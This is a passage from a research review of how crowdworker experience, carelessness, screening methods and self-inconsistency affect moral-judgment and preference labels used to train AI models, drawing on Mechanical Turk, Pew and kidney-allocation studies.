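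Schwitzgebel and Cushman also provide some evidence that familiarity alone doesn't shift the average rating. Among the philosophers, 77% knew the trolley problem and a related moral doctrine, compared with 9% of the other academics. Yet being a philosopher explained only about 0.4% of the variation in ratings of the diverting case. Philosophers judged it very slightly less harshly, while Mechanical Turk workers who had taken the experiments before tended to judge it more harshly. This isn't decisive, because philosophers differ from other academics in more than familiarity, but it makes it less likely that having met the dilemma before has a large effect on everyone.

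### Whether experience wears out generosity

The dispute over "intuitive cooperation" is about how people behave with real money. It centers on a game in which four players each receive a small sum, such as 40 cents, and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so players get back only half a cent for each cent they put in. In 2012, David Rand and colleagues reported that people gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. They inferred that people cooperate intuitively but become selfish when they reflect.

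The effect then gradually disappeared from Rand's own Mechanical Turk experiments. By April 2013, the typical US worker in a survey reported that they had played ten such games. Rand and colleagues proposed that this experience had eroded the intuition, and they found the effect among people who said they had never played but not among the others.

In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) tried to reproduce the effect in a series of experiments and failed. The last one used only workers who reported no experience. The 38 who decided quickly gave 19.4 cents out of 40 on average, and the 36 who waited gave 21.7, the opposite of what Rand's account predicts. A sample of 74 can't rule out a modest effect, and the experiment relies on the same kind of self-report that Rand used. But the result removes the easiest defence of the original finding, that the replications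 failed because the workers had played too often.

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also doubted that one earlier game could undo a habit learned over a lifetime. In their first experiment, at most 43% of participants understood how the payments worked, so it is unclear what the rest could have learned from playing.

Both sides were arguing about a difference between conditions. For the average gift, the closest comparison is between that last experiment, in which newcomers gave about 21 cents, and an otherwise identical one open to experienced workers, who gave about 24 cents. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

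### What annotators learn over thousands of items

Most of these experiments compare people who have never seen a task with people who have, or workers who have completed few tasks with workers who have completed many. None follows the same person from their first label to their five-thousandth. The trolley shift should level off quickly if it comes from having seen the other version of the dilemma once, but it could keep growing if annotators gradually form a rule and apply it to everything. Measuring how the shift changes would require giving the same unfamiliar items to randomly chosen annotators early and late in their work, then comparing the average verdicts.

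Annotators rarely see the same item many times, but they see many similar ones. Woike tested whether answers carry over between similar questions by altering the bat-and-ball problem. In one version, the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, so the ball costs 10 cents. An answer of 5 cents suggests that the person remembered the original puzzle. Time on the platform affected answers to both the original and altered questions. Similarly, an annotator who has given low ratings to a hundred answers about poisoning someone might give a low rating to a useful answer about keeping poisons away from children. That would be an error in applying a judgment, even if the annotator's moral views had not changed.

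Annotators can also learn what their reviewers accept. Mechanical Turk workers have a reason to, because a requester can reject their work and lower their approval rating. The trolley experiments provide little evidence about this kind of learning because nobody marks the answers right or wrong. Labelling projects often mark answers this way, using *gold questions*, which have answers the organiser fixed in advance.

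Suppose 60% of annotators initially judge a kind of act wrong, but the gold answer is "acceptable", and after feedback 90% of their labels match it. Agreement between two annotators rises from 52% to 82%, and the majority verdict reverses. In Coyne's terms, this is successful training if the annotators are there to extend the developer's judgment, but if they are there to show what the public thinks, their labels no longer provide that evidence.

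Experienced workers also learn to recognise an *attention check*, a question with one obviously correct answer that catches people who aren't reading. In their second study, Robinson and colleagues included four checks, such as the statement "I am not reading the questions in this survey". In the standard sample, 91% of workers passed all four, compared with 79% in the inexperienced sample. The researchers also used a test that is harder to spot, with ten pairs of opposite statements scattered through a personality questionnaire, such as being organized and being disorganized. The two samples were about equally consistent, scoring 93.7 and 94.1 out of 100, although the experienced workers finished the study in about 12 minutes and the newcomers took almost 19.

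## Inattentive workers and the screening of Mechanical Turk

In the early 2010s, most researchers who tested the quality of answers from Mechanical Turk were reassured by the results. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes an early test in which workers filled in personality questionnaires almost exactly as consistently as people who answered in person, even when they were paid one cent. By 2016, nearly half the studies in top psychology journals used the platform, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022).

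In 2018, researchers noticed that many workers were answering open questions with nonsense and agreeing with statements that contradicted each other. The answers seemed to come from a handful of places, so researchers suspected bots. Later work pointed instead to people outside the United States who disguised their location to reach better-paid American surveys. The pandemic then brought many new workers. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite evidence that samples from March 2020 were less attentive than earlier ones, though demographically more representative.

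### Why a high approval rating stopped meaning much

Mechanical Turk's main safeguard was the approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that the people who posted them had accepted. Researchers commonly required 95%. The rating is informative only if people reject bad work, and they hardly ever did. Hauser and colleagues report that, of the thousands of researchers who used CloudResearch (formerly TurkPrime), 49% had never rejected a task and another 38% had rejected fewer than 1%. Across 40 million tasks the rejection rate was 0.5%, while studies of careless answering most often put the share of poor responses at 8% to 12%.

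Researchers had reasons to be lenient. Many ethics boards don't let them withhold payment, checking takes time, and a mistaken rejection punishes someone who worked in good faith. But this leniency meant that a careless worker could keep an excellent rating, so the long record that *SHARD* required may reflect persistence more than care.

Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, tested 564 of the platform's top workers. All had an approval rating of at least 98%, at least 1,000 approved tasks, and the "Master" qualification, which Bai and colleagues also required. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, the study offered $22 an hour, compared with a platform median of about $3. Even so, 22.3% failed at least one of three checks.

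That figure depends heavily on what counts as failing. Ninety-four people failed the "honesty check", in which they reported how much effort they had made and whether their data were valid, but someone who admits to a middling effort hasn't necessarily clicked at random. Only 31 failed a logic check and 27 finished too fast, so at most 58 people, or 10%, failed either of these checks. The logic check was also strict, because workers failed unless they "strongly agreed" that they would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper. Still, a tenth is a lot for a group chosen for its quality.

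### What each check catches and misses

The simplest check is an *instructed answer*, a question that tells people which option to select. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, a study for the Pew Research Center of more than 60,000 interviews from six sources, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose "Silver" from a list. They separately classed respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. Of these bogus respondents, 84% passed the check by choosing "Silver". Someone who is skimming can spot an instruction like this, and regular workers learn to look for it.

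A *trick instruction* is harder to spot. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, ended a study of moral dilemmas with a long question whose text told participants to ignore all the options and move to the next screen. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, a similar item distinguished between respondents better than absurd statements did, because far more people passed the absurd ones. A trick instruction still fails to catch inattentive workers who have seen the trick before. It also tests attention at only one moment, so a worker who stopped paying attention in the middle of a 48-dilemma study could start again in time to pass.

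*Comprehension questions* ask about something the participant has just read. Ng and colleagues had people type "Dan went to the store to buy fruit", then asked where Dan had probably gone and what he had bought. Such questions catch people with little English as well as people who aren't reading. But a worker can understand who pushes whom in a trolley dilemma without thinking about whether the push is wrong.

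Researchers set a minimum *response time*, which Saravanos and colleagues based on a reading speed of 200 words a minute. In the Pew study, 87% of bogus respondents passed the speed check. A minimum time can't detect someone who leaves the page open while doing something else. It may also penalise experienced workers, who in Robinson and colleagues' study were much faster than newcomers but about equally consistent.

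Identical answers down a page suggest inattention when the page mixes statements that point in opposite directions. If every statement describes a serious wrong, a worker who answers "very bad" throughout may be sincere. Checking for identical answers also misses inattentive workers who vary their clicks a little but stay on one side of the scale.

Researchers look for duplicate or foreign locations by comparing IP addresses, which roughly indicate where a device connects to the internet. About 5% of Pew's crowdsourced respondents had foreign addresses, most often in the Seychelles or India. Removing them still left 4% of the sample bogus. Workers can hide their location with a virtual private network, and honest people can share an address. Kauffman (2026), a former worker, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the platform's security system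 could ban members of the same household for sharing one.

When Pew asked a free-text question about what people would like elected leaders in Washington to get done, 176 respondents pasted in text from websites. Two-thirds of the plagiarised answers came from biographies of George Washington, apparently because respondents had typed the question into a search engine. Someone has to read the answers to notice this, and a worker can now get a relevant reply from a chatbot instead.

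Combining checks helps, but even a strict combination misses some people it should exclude. In an extreme case, *Changes in substance use, recovery, and quality of life* reported that only 5% of its Mechanical Turk data passed every check. An analysis of IP addresses then indicated that 19% of the people who passed were outside the United States.

Strict screening can also exclude attentive workers. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, kept only check questions that at least 95% of people in good samples answer correctly. If a survey uses four such questions and people's mistakes are independent, requiring a perfect score could exclude up to 19% of attentive people. Excluding only those who fail two or more would remove about 1%.

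### How many people moral-dilemma studies discard

Of the 217 Mechanical Turk workers who started Ng and colleagues' first experiment, 16 didn't finish, 25 failed the trick instruction and 11 more failed the questions about Dan. That left 165 people to analyse, or 76% of those who started. All of them had an approval rating of at least 95%.

Other studies of moral dilemmas lost fewer people. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) asked workers to enter a particular digit. They dropped 24 people who finished the survey in under 300 seconds, and analysed 194. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* recruited 2,282 people on Prolific, a rival platform. Removing anyone who failed one of three attention checks or finished in under five minutes left 1,998, a loss of 12%.

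These rates show that psychologists routinely exclude between a tenth and a quarter of participants in moral dilemma studies. An AI developer who keeps every label from a similar pool is therefore training on answers that a psychologist would have excluded. The rates don't measure how common carelessness is, because each study used different exclusion rules.

### Careless answers often lean towards yes

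Careless respondents can bias results as well as add noise, because in many surveys they favor one answer instead of answering at random. Pew's bogus respondents approved of nearly everything, including President Trump's performance (78%) and the health care law known as Obamacare (84%). These figures are partly circular, because approving of everything was one way to be classed as bogus. But when Kennedy and colleagues excluded the people who did so, 80% of respondents who had taken the survey more than once still approved of the law, against about 50% of the public in another poll. The pattern remained when the order of the options changed, so people were choosing the positive answer and not just the first one.

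Bogus respondents had only a small effect on the results of most questions. Removing them from the crowdsourced sample lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction from 37% to 33%. Results for questions without an obviously positive answer, such as party affiliation, hardly changed.

Inattentive workers distort results much more when hardly anyone would honestly answer yes. In a 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 4% of Americans said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,288 people and got the same 4%. They also asked the first 600 whether they had ever suffered a *fatal* heart attack, and 5.8% said yes. In that sample, 37.9% of people who failed a quality check reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product, compared with 1.3% of those who passed.

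In the second sample, nobody classed as a good respondent reported swallowing cleaner. This result is weaker than it looks, because Litman and colleagues also questioned people who made that claim and reclassified those whose answers didn't hold up. The last remaining person claimed to be 20 years old, to have four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds.

Opinion surveys are vulnerable in the same way. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. The result, which made international news, was almost certainly wrong.

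Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality* that Douglas Ahler and co-authors found implausibly many Mechanical Turk workers claiming rare characteristics, and that the number rose over time. Some researchers take this as evidence of insincere answers, while others think inattention could produce the same pattern. Either way, these answers weaken experiments, because people who answer without regard to which version of a question they saw shrink the difference between the versions, just as random clicking shrinks a reward gap.

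### A view that one person in a hundred holds

Suppose 1% of people think a certain act is acceptable, and a survey asks, "Is this act acceptable?" If 5% of respondents are careless and always answer yes, while everyone else answers sincerely, the recorded share is

5% + (95% × 1%) = 5.95%.

Apparent support is six times actual support, and 84% of the yes answers come from careless respondents. The same 5% of careless respondents would barely change the measured support for a popular view.

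| People who really hold the view | Recorded if 5% always answer yes | Recorded if 5% answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 3.45% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 88% |

If each act has a single annotator, as most rules in Social Chemistry 101 do, about six in 100 labels for such acts would be "acceptable", compared with one in 100 if all annotators were sincere. If the majority of three labels decided instead, the verdict would be incorrect about once in 100 acts, compared with three times in 10,000 with sincere annotators.

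An attention check that 84% of careless people pass, as in the Pew study, would lower the recorded share only from 5.95% to 5.2%. The check would have to catch about four-fifths of careless people to bring the share below 2%.

Changing the question works better. If the survey asked, "Is this act wrong?", the same careless people would condemn it, and apparent acceptance would be 0.95%. Giving each wording to half the respondents would produce an average of 3.45%, the same as if careless people answered at random. Their answers would still add error, but would no longer favor one side.

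Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured the tendency to agree with survey statements by randomly assigning people to see either a political claim or its negation. The wording shifted apparent belief by about 12 percentage points on Lucid, a large marketplace for survey respondents, and by about 5 on Forthright, a panel with better data quality. The researchers recommend showing both statements and asking which is more likely to be true. A comparison of two model responses already has this form, so there is no "yes" to click, though a careless annotator may still favor one side of the screen.

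### What vetting restored

In 2020, CloudResearch began running its own tests of Mechanical Turk workers. Workers choose which of four words is closest in meaning to a target word, and the library of questions is large enough that they can't easily memorise the answers. The company also tracks which workers researchers repeatedly exclude from later studies, and looks for false locations and software that fills in forms. By 2022 it had approved about 100,000 workers and blocked about 65,000.

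Rivera and colleagues tested the effect with three samples. In June 2020 they gave questionnaires about politics, prejudice and morality to 274 unvetted workers, all with approval ratings of at least 95%. They repeated the study with 306 vetted workers in July and another 300 in August 2021. Several questionnaires included reversed statements, so anyone who agreed with the regular statements should have disagreed with the reversed ones. In the unvetted sample, people who agreed more with the regular statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones. In the vetted samples they tended to agree less with the reversed ones, as expected.

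The table gives Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a person's answers to the items on one scale fit together. A value near 1 means they fit very closely.

| Scale | Reversed statements? | Unvetted, June 2020 | Vetted, July 2020 | Vetted, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | Yes | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Belief that the world is dangerous | Yes | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
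| Fairness | No | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Purity | No | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On the last two scales, respondents state how much money they would need to do things most people consider immoral. The unvetted workers looked more consistent than the vetted ones on these scales, probably because many unvetted workers kept to one side of the scale regardless of the item. A developer who chose annotators by their consistency on such items would therefore have chosen the worse sample.

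The unvetted answers also failed a test of validity. Conservatives usually score lower than liberals on a measure of concern for social justice, but in the unvetted sample they scored slightly higher. Both vetted samples showed the usual pattern. Attention checks within the survey then added little. In the July sample, they raised the average correlation between conservatism and related attitudes from 0.35 to 0.38.

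The unvetted and vetted samples came from different months, so vetting may not explain the whole improvement. Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting three groups of about 300 workers for the same study: approved workers, blocked workers, and standard workers who met the usual requirements. Approved workers answered an average of 5.25 of six reading questions correctly, standard workers 4.61 and blocked workers 3.57. In the same study, 3% of approved workers, 19% of standard workers and 36% of blocked workers said they would pay more than $20 for a soda.

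CloudResearch sells these services, and its staff helped write both papers, though unaffiliated researchers analysed the data for Rivera and colleagues. Douglas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Their total spending per good respondent was $4.36 on Mechanical Turk, $2.00 through CloudResearch and $1.90 on Prolific.

### Who is left after screening

Removing inattentive workers can also change the demographics of the sample. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of earlier work, reports that women, older adults, professionals and students are more likely to pass attention checks. Saravanos and colleagues found no such differences among their elite workers, perhaps because the platform's requirements had already narrowed the pool.

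Some of the apparent change is not real, because careless people also give false answers about themselves. Rivera and colleagues' unvetted sample was 70% male and leaned conservative, while the vetted sample a month later was 47% male and leaned liberal. Rivera and colleagues doubted that the first group's answers were accurate. In the Pew study, 30% of bogus respondents identified as Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. About 12% of the people recorded as Hispanic were therefore bogus, three times the overall rate. A developer who gave that group extra weight to make the sample more representative would also give extra weight to its bogus answers.

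Cruz and colleagues found that attention checks may not remove such false patterns. On Lucid, people who claimed a postgraduate degree were the most likely to agree with whatever statement they saw, contrary to decades of survey research. The pattern was weaker but remained among people who passed every check. It disappeared on Forthright, where the researchers could compare each person's stated education with the company's records.

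*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026) is the broadest comparison of online samples on both attentiveness and representativeness, with 13,053 people from nine sources. Samples with demographic quotas were more representative, even in attitudes that the quotas didn't cover, but their answers were often lower in quality. The same tension appears in a 2019 comparison by Chandler and colleagues. Only 68% of the less experienced Prime Panels participants passed the initial screen, compared with 94% of the Mechanical Turk workers.

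Stagnaro and colleagues also found that two attention checks early in a study improved answer quality without making the sample less representative. According to an online summary of the paper, the average score on their quality index rose from 0.771 to 0.822. Heavier filtering affected representativeness most on Lucid.

Simple arithmetic suggests why light screening does little harm. In the earlier example, 70% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group judge an act wrong. If 95% of the first group and only 75% of the second pass the check, the recorded share rises from 55% to just under 57%, a small shift for such a large gap in pass rates. By comparison, if a fifth of annotators always clicked "acceptable", the share would fall by 11 points. Screening shifts the result more when the groups disagree more, and it may remove so many members of a small group that the remaining answers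 are a poor guide to the group's views.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026. On August 25, Amazon announced that it would close the service, which shut down on September 30 after 21 years. Amazon gave no specific reason, according to Abdullahi's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) reports that the platform had by then lost ground to Prolific and to firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit people to train AI models.

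The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two Amazon services that developers used to label data and review model outputs. CloudResearch's *MTurk Is Shutting Down. Migrate to Connect AI* (2026) warned customers that workers' identities could not be carried over to any other platform. Researchers had used those identities to exclude careless workers and previous participants from new studies. Ng and colleagues, for example, barred anyone who had judged the same dilemmas for their laboratory before. A former Mechanical Turk worker who joins another platform has no such record there, but may still remember the dilemmas.

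## The same kidney-allocation choice asked repeatedly

Someone who reads a moral question carefully may still answer it differently a week later. An ordinary labelling project can't detect this because each annotator usually judges an item only once. Psychologists measure this inconsistency with *test–retest* studies, in which the same people answer the same questions on separate occasions.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two such studies for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruiting 30 and then 82 workers from Prolific. In each session, workers saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. They could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their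 details to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They also barred anyone who had taken part in their earlier kidney studies. They discarded any session in which a worker failed an attention check by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten.

Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one patient had waited longer (seven years against one), could work more hours and was of normal weight, while the other was morbidly obese. Participants chose the patient who had waited longer 99.5% of the time. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and was supporting an elderly relative. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants' choices split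 53 to 47.

*Response stability* is the share of occasions on which a person gives their own most frequent answer:

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times they saw the pair.

Someone who chooses the same patient on 17 of 20 occasions has a stability of 85%. In the second study, average stability was 99.0–99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the controversial ones. According to the abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time, but the average rates for individual pairs in the two studies were 10–14%. Only five of the 52 people analysed in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

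The lowest possible score is 50%, but random answers usually score higher because whichever answer a person gives more often counts as their usual one. Someone who flipped a coin each time would average about 59% over 20 occasions and 66% over six.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with more people. They recruited 1,410 participants through the survey company Qualtrics for up to five sessions, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each patient in this study was described by eight details. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs, and was higher when the details were more evenly balanced between the two patients.

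### How self-contradiction limits agreement

A stability of 86% sounds high, but it implies frequent contradictions. If a person gives their usual answer with probability *s* on each occasion, independently of the other occasions, then the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ is

2*s*(1 − *s*) = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%.

In a group whose stability averages 86%, people contradict themselves less often if some are steadier than others. For example, if half the group has a stability of 100% and the other half 72%, the first half never contradict themselves and the second half do so 40% of the time, for an average of 20%. Boerstler and colleagues found a spread about this wide on the controversial pairs.

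Self-contradiction also limits how often two annotators can agree. If both have the same usual answer and each gives it 86% of the time (a stability, *s*, of 0.86), they agree when both give that answer or both give the other one, which happens 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. If the two usual answers are equally common across the dataset, the highest possible kappa is (2*s* − 1)², or 0.52.

| Response stability of both annotators | Chance that one annotator's two answers differ | Highest agreement between annotators | Highest kappa |
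|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 95% | 10% | 91% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 18% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 86% | 24% | 76% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 32% | 68% | 0.36 |

A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless workers are asked some questions more than once. The three workers in *SHARD* reached a kappa of 0.48 when comparing responses for helpfulness. If they repeated their own answers 86% of the time, they agreed almost as well as they could have, but if they did so 95% of the time, most of the gap from perfect agreement comes from differences between the workers.

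People also agree only partly with their own earlier answers in other subjective labelling tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 between their own earlier and later labels, and about 0.32 between different people's labels. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports correlations of 0.79 between the same person's answers and 0.67 between different people's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies contradictions in existing preference datasets.

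The ceiling assumes that annotators depart from their usual answers independently. Their agreement can exceed it if something moves them all in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts, including some on which they had initially disagreed strongly. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first scores.

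When people change their answers at random, the gap between the scores a reward model gives the options shrinks, just as it does when people click carelessly. Departing from the usual answer 14% of the time is equivalent to flipping a coin 28% of the time.

The option most people usually favor still gets most of the choices if both groups are equally inconsistent, but it can lose if its supporters are less consistent. Suppose 55% of people usually favor patient A and choose A 80% of the time, while the other 45% usually favor patient B and choose B 95% of the time. Patient A then receives only 46% of the choices, and collecting more labels won't correct the result.

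### Comparison with sacrificial dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people also change their minds about sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem. Prolific workers rated six dilemmas from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then rated them again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed but the acts the same. On average, 14% of the 288 people analysed crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Their ratings shifted by an average of 3.6 points. About 11% more moved onto or off the neutral midpoint.

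The 8–20% range is not directly comparable to the kidney study's 6–20%, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted contradictions between two occasions, while the kidney researchers counted departures from a person's usual answer. If everyone were equally stable, a 14% reversal rate would correspond to a response stability of about 92%. By that measure, verdicts on the dilemmas were steadier than choices on the controversial kidney pairs. The neutral option in the dilemmas may explain part of the difference, because people undecided about a kidney pair still had to choose a patient.

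### Do people change how they decide?

Six repeated pairs are too few to show much about how a person decides in general, so both kidney teams fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Each model estimates, for example, how much weight the person gives to years on the waiting list compared with years of life gained. Keswani and colleagues then ran each person's models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated *model stability*, which is Cohen's kappa for the two models' choices. If the two models choose the same patient in 80% of pairs, and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

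Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12), but the time between sessions accounted for just over 1% of the variation in model stability.

Some of the disagreement between models is a side effect of fitting each one to only 60 choices. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. In the second study, models fitted to these simulated participants' sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore appear even if the person's way of deciding never changed, provided real people's rules are about as easy to fit as the simulated one.

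Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person's separate sessions. This gap understates how much more alike one person's sessions are, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, and the extra data reduced fitting error.

Keswani and colleagues also tested how instability affects prediction. They split participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability, which left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. When they trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points.

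Some of that error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 14% of the time. Random variation alone wouldn't make predictions worse over time, though. In three of four tests, errors for the doubly unstable group rose with the number of questions since training, which suggests that some of these people changed how they decided.

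Instability also complicates *active learning*, in which an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to select the next question. These algorithms often choose questions whose answers they can't yet predict, and these may be the close calls on which people are least consistent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues ran simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) and found that active learning can still work if instability is fairly small and the algorithm's model roughly matches how the person decides.

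### Why the answers change

Random clicking can explain very little of the instability in Boerstler and colleagues' studies. It would affect easy and controversial pairs alike, but answers to the easy pairs changed at most about 1% of the time, so no more than about 2% of answers could have been random. People may still have paid too little attention to weigh the hard cases, since easy ones can be answered consistently at a glance.

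Mouse slips are also unlikely to be a major cause. In the second study, workers saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

On the most evenly split pair, workers took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so they were not simply rushing. Average stability across all six pairs was 93.1% for all answers and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. A minimum response time would therefore do little to remove this kind of inconsistency.

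The best-supported explanation is that people change their answers when two patients seem almost equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate a priority score for every patient. On controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The number of details that differed between the patients mattered much less. One easy pair differed in all five details, as the controversial pairs did, but had a stability of 99%.

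In this kind of analysis, carelessness can look like difficulty. A person who answers erratically will seem to give little weight to anything, so every choice will look close. Boerstler and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. The later study's difficulty formula doesn't include that step, so the study's similar finding is weaker evidence.

Keswani and colleagues also found that participants with stable responses simplified their decisions over time, relying increasingly on the one detail that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, since each session took about 22 minutes, or they may have been working out what they cared about. Either way, simplifying probably makes answers more consistent, so it can't explain why other participants kept contradicting themselves.

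If a developer repeats questions as a routine check and keeps only the most consistent annotators, the answers could become less valid, because the developer might be selecting people who ignore things they believe are important. Among people who completed all five sessions, those with the most stable responses also showed the largest gap between how important they said each detail was and how much it seemed to affect their choices. This evidence is thin, because the difference between groups was only borderline significant and two similar comparisons found no difference.

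Participants whose responses and models were both unstable changed the weights they gave to different details more than any other group did. They also answered faster than people with unstable responses but stable models, which is consistent with less deliberation. Keswani and colleagues report that the doubly unstable group's shift in weights grew strongly over the sessions, but their measure is a running total of changes, which can never fall, so the comparison with other groups is more informative than the growth.

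Response stability ignores the order of the answers, so it can't distinguish a real change of mind from wavering. Someone who chooses patient A seven times and then patient B three times scores 70%, as does someone who scatters the three B answers among the others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested for lasting changes by asking participants to rate the dilemmas a third time. People who had reversed their verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again, whereas a change based on reasons should usually last. About 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one. These people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Self-reports are imperfect, but real changes of mind don't seem to be the main cause of reversals over one or two weeks.

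### What heavy dropout could hide

Many people left these studies before the researchers could measure how stable their answers were. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 of their 30 recruits and 52 of their 82, because the others answered fewer than half of the questions. Of Keswani and colleagues' 1,410 recruits, 1,227 remained after the attention checks, but only 404 had at least three valid sessions and 132 had all five.

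The people who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the published figures may understate instability. If instability averaged 14% among the 404 who stayed and was twice as high among the other 823 who passed the checks, the overall figure would be 23%. But people with firm views might also have left out of boredom, which would make the published figures too high. Participants saw each repeated pair twice per session, so Keswani and colleagues could check how often even those who completed only one session contradicted themselves, but they report results only for the 404.

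Dropout may also have affected the division into stable and unstable groups. Keswani and colleagues define a person's overall model stability as the sum of the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions, so someone with three sessions has two scores to add and someone with five has four. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, some people may have been classed as unstable because they stopped early.

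### Which answer should a model follow?

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a model should follow a person's earlier answer, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. They argue that it depends on why the answer changed. Later choices are a better guide if people gradually work out what they value, but earlier ones are better if people grow tired and start ignoring relevant details. Some people who keep contradicting themselves may not have settled views yet, so a developer could ask them more questions or point out the contradictions.

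When someone answers the same kidney-allocation question differently over time, some existing training methods give more weight to recent choices, which suits a real change of mind, while others treat the inconsistency as noise. Researchers often can't tell from the choices alone which assumption is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third round showed that many changes didn't last, which is evidence against automatically preferring a person's latest answer. When someone's answers fluctuate without a trend, their most common answer is a better estimate of their view than their first or last. If they choose each patient about half the time, the most accurate record is that they have no clear preference.

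The order of one person's answers matters less for a model meant to reflect the public, unless experience shifts most annotators' answers in the same direction. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often individuals changed their answers, but not whether the group's overall verdict changed over the two weeks.

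## Near-identical prompts rated by the same people in PRISM and PluriHarms

The kidney researchers repeated questions on purpose, but most preference datasets contain no planned repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, 2026) therefore searched two existing datasets for people who had happened to rate near-identical material more than once. If someone's scores for the same thing are far apart, at least one is a poor guide to what that person prefers.

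### Two datasets with 100-point scales

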